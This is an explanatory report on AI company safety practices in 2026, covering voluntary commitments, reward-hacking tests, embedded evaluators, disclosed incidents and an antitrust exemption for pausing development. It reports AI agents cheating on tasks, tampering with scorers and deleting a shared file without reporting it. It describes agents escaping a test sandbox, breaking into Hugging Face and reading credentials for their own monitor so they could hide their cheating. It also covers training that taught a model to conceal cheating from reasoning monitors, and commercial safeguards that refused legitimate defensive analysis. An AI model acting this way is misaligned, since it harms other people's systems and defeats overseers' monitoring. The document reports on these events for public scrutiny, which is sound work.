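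The race models give Anthropic's reasoning some support, because in them a lab that holds back alone loses ground to its rivals. The lab's restraint still makes the race safer, but the public gets most of that benefit while the lab falls behind, so a company with shareholders is unlikely to keep such a promise for long.

When one company weakens its safety promises, others may also use that as an excuse to weaken theirs. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them further. The Index's experts saw something similar. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if competitors are less careful, and Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their promises to pause.

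Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless. "Worthless" is too strong, because the labs still voluntarily publish risk reports and run tests, and Anthropic announced its change instead of quietly ignoring the old policy. However, it withdrew the promise that would have required the largest sacrifice, and gave competition as part of the reason. This is strong evidence against relying on voluntary commitments where safety and market position conflict.

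By summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three would stop only if well-funded developers in several countries, including the US and China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None offered to go first or said what should trigger a pause.

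### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of three things:

- The company warns that recursively self-improving AI, which does the work of building better AI, could escape human control, yet races to build it first.
- It uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges".
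- It has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests.

The first signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signers rarely agree about AI, since they include both AI safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that the statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

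The first charge is well founded, because Anthropic's own share prospectus describes self-improving AI as central to staying competitive. The second charge is right about the pledges but wrong to say "quietly", since Anthropic announced the new policy on its website and the Wall Street Journal and TIME covered it.

The third is harder to judge. Anthropic has asked for compulsory tests and a government power to block releases, which most of its rivals have not. But Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in autumn 2026, would have overridden many state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill was not clearly better than passing no bill.

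Some signers have business interests in AI. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts open models that strict rules might limit. These interests don't make the charges false, but the number of signatures adds little to the evidence for them.

Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, one of the Index's seven experts, all signed the statement against Anthropic, even though the company has the best grade in the Index. Their position is consistent, because the Index compares companies with each other, while the statement is about whether Anthropic meets the demands of its technology. As Mowshowitz wrote of Anthropic, a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". The three signatures also make it unlikely that Anthropic came first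 because the graders favored it.

The statement calls on people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power", but doesn't propose a break-up or any other remedy. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) likewise objects both to the technology Anthropic is building and to the power it is gathering. AI safety researchers usually use "risk" to mean the first, while critics of corporate power usually use it to mean the second.

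### How often AI agents cheat

A company can write a good policy and still release a badly behaved model, so some testers measure the models directly. On 1 December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, which is reaching a goal by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. For each of 20 models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which the AI agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

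The scenarios involve ordinary work tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Other agents tampered with the program that scored their work. Gray Swan ran each version of a scenario five times because the same model may cheat in one run and not in the next.

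| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the seven best models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Open models from Nvidia and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, though Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did even worse.

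Google's results range almost as widely as the whole field's. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Flash models are Google's faster, cheaper ones, and this one is from an earlier generation, so progress may explain part of the gap. But Hydrogen and Neon are both Gemini 4 models, and one cheated more than twice as often as the other. Google clearly has the skill and money to build an agent that seldom cheats, but it has also released one that cheats most of the time. Customers and regulators therefore have to judge each model separately rather than rely on the company's name.

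Gray Swan also tests whether people can write prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Single attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon, but attackers can try repeatedly. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts against Astra or 11 against Neon. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can block a user who keeps trying, so these figures are only a rough guide to the difference between the models.

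Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. Developers can still train on similar tasks, which may stop a model from cheating in the ways a test covers without making it more honest elsewhere. A model may also behave better when it detects a test than in ordinary use.

Other tests give reason for caution about the leaders. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that all five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it examined broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When testers asked afterwards, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. The true rates of rule-breaking could be higher than reported, because the institute used another AI model to search the records and it may have missed some cases. In a separate test, the institute's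 *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that an earlier version of Gray Swan's best performer behaved worse than older OpenAI models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can't learn much about what happens inside a lab from public documents or tests of released models. In the Index, the experts complained that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that some companies paid their own evaluators. New York's emissions-testing garages had the same conflict of interest. Anthropic and OpenAI have given outsiders more access since the Index came out.

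In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have much the same access as employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI chose more organisations and gave each a narrower task. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

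These terms are better than anything the companies offered before, but their value will depend on how the companies use them. "Confidential information" could cover a trade secret or an embarrassing test result. A delay of a few months could make a warning about a new model useless, and an evaluator that hopes to keep its access may find it hard to refuse a delay. The comparison with bank examiners also overstates METR's power. The law gives examiners their powers, so a bank can't turn them away and they can order it to change its practices, while METR can only publish what it finds.

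Publishing findings can be enough to prompt changes when a company is willing to listen. METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's system for monitoring the AI agents it uses internally had gaps. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, as it explained in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026).

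OpenAI deserves some credit for letting outsiders examine a sensitive system and publish an unflattering report. But only three months earlier, the Index had ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment and praised its work with outside testers. A scorecard based on public information could not have found these gaps. Companies with lower grades may well have worse gaps, or none, and nobody outside would know. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord, though visiting auditors may see less than evaluators who stay.

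### Whether bigger companies do better

Scores in the Index rise with company size only at the bottom of the table, which counts against the idea that large firms are the best stewards of AI. The three smallest developers (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral) average 0.56, and the platform firms (Google, Meta and Alibaba) average 1.40. But OpenAI and Anthropic average 2.47, although Google is richer than either and has been building AI for longer. Money doesn't guarantee a passing grade, since xAI scored 0.65 with the backing of SpaceX.

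With only nine companies, the pattern could easily have other explanations. Two of the three smallest developers are Chinese, and China's regulations require less public documentation. Small developers also tend to have less capable models and fewer staff to write reports about them. Comparing Alibaba with Z.ai is fairer, because both are Chinese and Alibaba is far larger. Alibaba scored 0.87 and Z.ai scored 0.88.

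The other measures provide no stronger evidence that larger companies do better on safety. Apple, one of the world's most valuable companies, came last in the study of the White House commitments, while four other giants scored at least 60%. In Gray Swan's test, Nvidia's open models did badly, and Google had both one of the better models and the worst one. The clearest pattern is that OpenAI and Anthropic do well on all three measures. Both were founded to develop AI safely, which may matter more than their size, but both have since weakened their promises.

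These scores compare different companies, so they can't show what would happen to one company if a court split it up. Each half of OpenAI, for example, would start with the same policies and models, and might keep or drop them. Changes within a company over time are a little more informative. Between the last two editions of the Index, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, and its grade slipped from C+ to C. This is weak evidence because it is a small change in one panel's judgment, but it doesn't support the idea that a lab becomes more careful as it gets richer.

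## Cases in which AI companies held back, disclosed or failed

Several times in 2026, an AI company had to choose between caution and something it wanted, such as sales or a government contract. Making that choice is a harder test of a company's responsibility than publishing a policy.

| Case | Company | Who noticed first | How the public learned | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
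| Limited release of Mythos | Anthropic, an independent lab | Anthropic | Anthropic, 7 April | Delayed sales and free use for partners |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI, an independent lab | Hugging Face, the victim | Hugging Face, 16 July | Delayed models and more monitoring |
| Training error | Google, a platform firm | Google | Google, 13 October | Almost none |
| Weaknesses in cryptography | Anthropic and OpenAI | Both labs, separately | US government, 2 December | Faster replacement of their own encryption |
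| Limits on military use | Anthropic | Both sides knew | Public argument, February | A government ban |
| Claude in the Maven system | Anthropic, through Palantir | Unclear | Press reports | None known |

Like the leaked documents, these cases are not a random sample, but here some of the selection favours the companies because they choose what to announce. A single case can still prove that something is possible, for example that a lab can hold back its best model and prosper. Only one of the six cases comes from a platform firm, so they cannot be used to rank platform firms against independent labs.

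### Mythos goes to defenders first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the general public. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos was very good at finding security flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them. The company published a 244-page description of the model, its first for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

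Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI* names Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among the partners. Particle News reported that Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

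By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in under seven weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Checking and repairing the flaws had become the slow part of the work. This limits the benefit of a head start, because any flaw left unrepaired will still be there when the next company builds a similar model.

Supporters of stewardship can say that Anthropic gave up income when no law required it to. Sceptics can answer that withholding a model as too dangerous to sell is excellent advertising, and that $100 million of free use costs Anthropic less than $100 million because the company sets the price. Both points seem right. The decision is good evidence that a lab will delay a product for safety, but weaker evidence that it will accept a lasting loss.

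The release also gave Anthropic the unusual power to decide whose software would be safer first. Starting with the largest companies made sense, since a flaw in Windows affects far more people than a flaw in a small firm's program. But two of the partners, Amazon and Google, are also Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and competitors. Feedbagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research* also relayed a report that unauthorised users had got into Mythos despite the restrictions.

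Anthropic's rivals later did something similar. In September, OpenAI said that only trusted testers would initially get access to the strongest hacking abilities of its new model, Astra (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). The same month, Google offered its new model to cybersecurity defenders first, according to Riley's *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (2026). Google, a platform company, therefore followed an example set by Anthropic, an independent lab.

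That is more encouraging than most of the race models would predict, but those models deal with the speed of development, and all three companies kept developing. A lab that limits who can use a finished AI model loses some sales but keeps its place in the race, so this kind of restraint is much easier to copy than a pause.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Anthropic's models also turned out to be good at breaking cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. In July the company published two results in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Mythos had found a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result endangered any system in use.

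Outsiders could check at least part of this work. As Cryptography Engineering (2026) explained, anyone can test a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code. A result that only makes an attack somewhat faster is harder to check, and an expert must confirm that even a computer-checked proof proves the right statement.

The companies handled a more serious discovery differently. On 2 December, US agencies announced that American companies had reported discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Each lab had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, told the government, and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The labs named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They also brought forward their own move to newer encryption standards, from several years away to the first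 half of 2027.

According to the statement, the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to*, took this as a strong sign that encryption was not about to collapse. Officials were less consistent. Three agencies jointly found no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency, one of the three, separately called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

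People outside the two labs and the government can't tell which description is better. They also can't check the labs' assurance that they reported the weaknesses promptly, because the labs are keeping the exact discovery dates secret. The main claim has some independent support. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed after a US briefing that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

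Secrecy is reasonable here, since publishing the methods would help attackers before anyone could replace the encryption. But it also means that only a very small group knows which encrypted data is easier to read. Bitcoin rose by about 3% around the time of the statement and then lost the gain, as traders tried to guess whether the weaknesses affected it, while someone inside either lab would have known. Critics who fear concentrated power can cite this case even if everyone involved behaved well.

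Two labs made such discoveries within months of each other, which suggests that others will too, and the joint statement mentions that American labs are not the only ones doing research. Careful labs can therefore give defenders some time, but how much depends on how far behind the next capable lab is. By disclosing, Anthropic and OpenAI lost some scientific credit and took on some engineering work. Neither had to give up a product, so the case is a weaker test of their willingness to make sacrifices than Mythos was.

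### Google's training error

On 13 October, Google disclosed a training mistake that nobody outside the company could have noticed. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch cheating or plans to cause harm. If training punishes a model for mentioning a forbidden shortcut, the model may learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally punished a model in this way.

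Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any model Google sells. During training, the model used words associated with cheating 61% less often, which would have looked like progress to someone who read only its reasoning. But signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of cheating that it did silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

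Together these figures imply that hidden cheating roughly quadrupled. If the model had cheated 100 times at the start, it would not have mentioned about 11 of those cases. At the end it would have cheated 126 times and not mentioned about 46. In a comparable run without the mistake, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

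Google found the error, explained it and gave competitors a reason to check their own training. A company that wanted only to look good would probably have left it out. Google risked little by disclosing it, though, because no customer had used the model and no regulator was investigating. The case shows that a platform firm will share an instructive mistake, but not whether Google would have been as open about the same mistake in Gemini itself, with a release date approaching.

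### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and the other was a stronger research prototype that it never intended to sell. AI agents running on the models found a way out of the closed test environment and onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

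Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the attack, its staff stopped it, and on 16 July the company made it public in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose AI was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An internal alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July. On 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were the attackers, and on 21 July it said so publicly.

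OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the attack quickly once it knew, but it didn't make the connection until a week after the most intense part had ended on 13 July. Its first public account, OpenAI (2026), credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion, and added that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 25*, relays a Reuters report that OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in only after Hugging Face had called the FBI and gone public.

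OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about the message board, but the staff on duty let the test continue. The attack on Hugging Face began less than two weeks later. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. They also got into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a tool meant to monitor them.

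OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August. The same day METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups that OpenAI had asked to investigate, published 91 pages of their own. They counted 1,200 agents on the message board and found that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They also corrected the usual explanation, which OpenAI had given in July, that the models attacked to get the answers to the test. According to METR and Redwood, the agents could already produce answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could hide their cheating from it.

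This correction is a strong argument for outside investigation. OpenAI made it possible by handing over about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including their reasoning. But it had asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings of May and June, so the public's knowledge of OpenAI's worst decisions comes from OpenAI itself. The company also hasn't published the instructions it gave the agents.

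Fortune (2026) quotes safety experts who had long expected that only a serious accident would lead to regulation, and who wondered whether this incident was it. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said it proved that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. His company makes money from open AI, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but one detail supports him. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. It used GLM-5.2 instead, an open model from Z.ai, the Chinese developer that received a D- in the AI Safety Index. If a few strict companies had controlled every capable model, Hugging Face would have found it harder to defend itself.

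Supporters of large firms can point to what OpenAI did next. On 18 August, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. It now checks its most capable models much more closely during training and testing, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A poorer lab might not be able to afford that. But OpenAI could also have afforded it before the attack, when it chose to monitor only the work it considered most dangerous.

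Anthropic, an independent lab like OpenAI, and Meta, a big technology company, both said within weeks that their models had also broken into real systems during testing. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers escaped tests, faked results or acted against their users' wishes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically. Without that tracking, 44 is a minimum, and nobody can use it to calculate a rate or compare companies.

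### Whether OpenAI's policy required a pause

The incident also tested a promise. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its voluntary safety policy, sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. For a Critical model, OpenAI promised safeguards during development, whether or not it planned a release, and promised to halt further development until it had specified them. A model counts as Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two tests:

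- It can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real systems without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported on 25 July that several critics thought the models had plainly crossed this line. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, asked whether OpenAI disputed the rating and whether it would have the required safeguards in place before continuing. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, noted that the prototype had worked alone for a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. He also saw a possible defence for OpenAI, since the flaws might not have covered "all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer directly and referred to its continuing review.

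In August, OpenAI said in a post on critical cyber capabilities that it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. It could not rule out that Astra was Critical, but Astra had played no part in the attack. OpenAI had already deactivated the prototype that led the attack. The company slowed down on safety grounds for the first time in its history, but told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026).

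The critics interpret the policy's purpose better, because a model that escapes a closed test and breaks into another company has done much of what the Critical level describes. OpenAI's reading of the wording is still defensible, since one successful attack doesn't prove that a model could succeed against "many" hardened systems. But the policy's second test requires only one successful attack, and whether this attack meets it depends on how new it was and how well Hugging Face had defended itself.

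Fortune (2026) reported a similar dispute in February, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing another model without safeguards that the High level required. OpenAI admitted that the wording of the requirement was "ambiguous" but said its critics had misread it. It argued that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, as the July agents later did for days.

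OpenAI began to rewrite the policy after the July incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The old version needed changes, but OpenAI had written the policy, decided whether it had broken it, and was now rewriting it. An outside body with the power to rate models would at least separate writing the policy and judging compliance from rewriting it.

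The policy also had a flaw that better wording would not fix. OpenAI turned off some of its models' usual safeguards to test how dangerous they were at their full ability. Under the policy, the strictest protections come after a model is rated Critical, so a developer that waits for the result of such a test runs it without them.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million, but refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted its suppliers to permit every lawful use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused the day before.

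President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that a foreign enemy might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued in March and said it could lose billions of dollars in sales. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, issued under a different law.

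This is the best evidence in the six cases that an AI company will accept a serious risk to its business for a principle, because Anthropic refused before it knew how much refusing would hurt it. The damage turned out to be bearable, and investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion in November. The refusal also improved its reputation with many customers, so in the long run it may have done the business little harm or even helped it.

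The government argued that elected leaders and the law decide how the armed forces operate, and that a commander can't depend on a supplier who may object during a war. Anthropic answered that the law had fallen behind. Agencies can already buy data about people's movements and web browsing, and AI could combine it into a detailed picture of almost anyone. Anthropic also considered present models too unreliable to control weapons on their own.

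Davidson and colleagues fear that AI could take over the work of soldiers and officials who could have refused to help with a coup. If that happens, a developer's refusal could replace some of the lost protection, which is a serious argument for letting a company refuse. But nobody elected Amodei, and voters can't remove him. A company able to deny a government essential technology could just as easily do so for bad reasons, such as to win a tax break or protect a foreign customer.

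How much a refusal matters also depends on the number of suppliers. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. It said its contract contained similar limits, though it accepted lawful use as the general standard and later strengthened the wording on surveillance. When there are several capable labs, a government can usually find one that will agree, so one company's refusal is a weak check. If there were only one lab, its refusal would be a powerful check, but nobody could easily restrain the lab itself. A break-up would reduce that danger but also make any one company's refusal less effective.

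### Claude and the Maven targeting system

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February, exposed another weakness in relying on a supplier. Maven, a military system from the software company Palantir, uses AI to help choose targets, and reportedly ran Claude at the time. It helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

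Press reports that cite US officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Nobody has shown publicly that Claude contributed to the choice of the school.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026). If so, Anthropic could not have checked whether the military was keeping to the company's limits. A supplier can object to a breach of contract only if it learns of it, which is difficult because of wartime secrecy, especially when the supplier sells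 through another company.

The limits would not have covered this strike in any case, because Anthropic objected only to weapons that act without a person. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many officers share that work, so each may have had much longer per target, but a person who approves targets that fast may do little more than confirm what the software proposes. Whether that counts as human control depends on how the armed forces train their staff and check their intelligence, which a software supplier has no authority to decide.

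Congress and the courts have the authority to limit how government agencies use AI. A law that banned mass surveillance with AI would bind every agency, so none could avoid the ban by switching suppliers, and inspectors with security clearance could examine records that Anthropic will never see. Until such a law exists, a company's refusal may be the only thing preventing a particular use, and it lasts only until the company changes its mind or the government finds another supplier.

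## The 2026 dispute over an antitrust exemption for slowing AI

Several American AI labs said in 2026 that they would slow down only if others did too, because a lab that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. But antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit or delay production, so AI companies asked the government for an exemption. People who favour working with the companies saw the request as a safety measure, while those who want to restrain them saw the beginnings of a cartel, a group of competitors that agree not to compete.

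### From an essay to a bill

The dispute began on 4 June, when Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay about recursive self-improvement without human help. Anthropic did not think AI had reached that point, but its engineers were already shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. The company warned that small faults in one model could grow as each model built the next, until people lost control. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that some people doubted such self-improvement was close.

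Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and expected to use it if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thought that pausing alone would only change which company was in front. The speed of progress makes this plausible. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, notes that according to METR, the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, if one lab paused for six months, its rivals' systems would by the end be able to complete tasks nearly three times as long. Felstead also mentions the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked every lab to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

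The idea gained support after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they wanted the option of a pause later.

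OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, as Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI had also helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Sam Altman said he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. The statement broke no law, because competitors may lawfully petition the government together, and it committed none of the companies to anything.

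Five days before the statement, a Democratic and a Republican senator had introduced a bill that would let the labs go further. Schiff and Banks (2026), in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, proposed to protect two kinds of cooperation:

- Companies could share information or help one another, in good faith, to deal with a serious AI security risk.
- They could agree to delay or limit the development, testing, release or use of AI to reduce such a risk, if they first sent written notice to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division.

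The risks include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and theft by China or another hostile state. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), a summary of the bill from Senator Schiff's office, emphasizes China. The White House has accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, which means training new models on the American models' answers.

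A company using the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that reducing the risk was essentially its only purpose. Even then, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop a joint delay by showing that the delay would probably increase the risks overall.

An earlier version gave the government more power to intervene. Latta (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, offered it in June as an addition to the House's defence bill. Companies would have had to notify the FTC as well, and either agency could have gone to court if it decided that they were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The July bill dropped the FTC's role and this broad ground for going to court. The July bill also has a gap that should worry critics, because it expressly rules out price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts when companies share information, but not when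 they agree on a delay, which is the likelier cover for a cartel. A delay meant to raise prices would still fail the test of purpose if someone could prove that intent.

### September: a lawsuit and an accord

On 4 September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on frontier labs to set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing AI development immediately. Their appeal, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), described coordinated pacing as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Such an agreement might expose the labs to penalties under federal antitrust law, and encouragement from state legislators is not a defence. A state can shield competitors from that law only if it adopts a clear policy and actively supervises how they carry it out.

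Amodei himself called for a slowdown that month, and OpenAI raised the question of antitrust law with Congress. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

Congress was unlikely to act quickly. By mid-September it had almost no time left before the midterm elections, though a few senators were still trying, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on the separate Senate bill after its introduction.

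The labs' lawyers had warned that coordination could lead to lawsuits, and one soon followed. On 21 September, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a claim that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying customers. The suit shows that the risk of litigation was real, but not that the companies had agreed to anything. OpenAI had stopped part of its training for two weeks that summer, but a company can slow down on its own without breaking antitrust law.

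The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", business slang for building barriers against competitors. Tim Wu, who had advised President Biden, made a similar complaint in 2023 about the largest firms' support for strict AI rules, so the suspicion exists in both parties. It applies less to a slowdown than to a licensing requirement, because smaller companies would have time to catch up if only the leading labs slowed down. A slowdown would keep competitors out if the agreement also bound the smaller companies, or if the leaders used it to stop Chinese developers from learning from their models.

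On 29 September the administration offered the companies a different arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before the standards exist.

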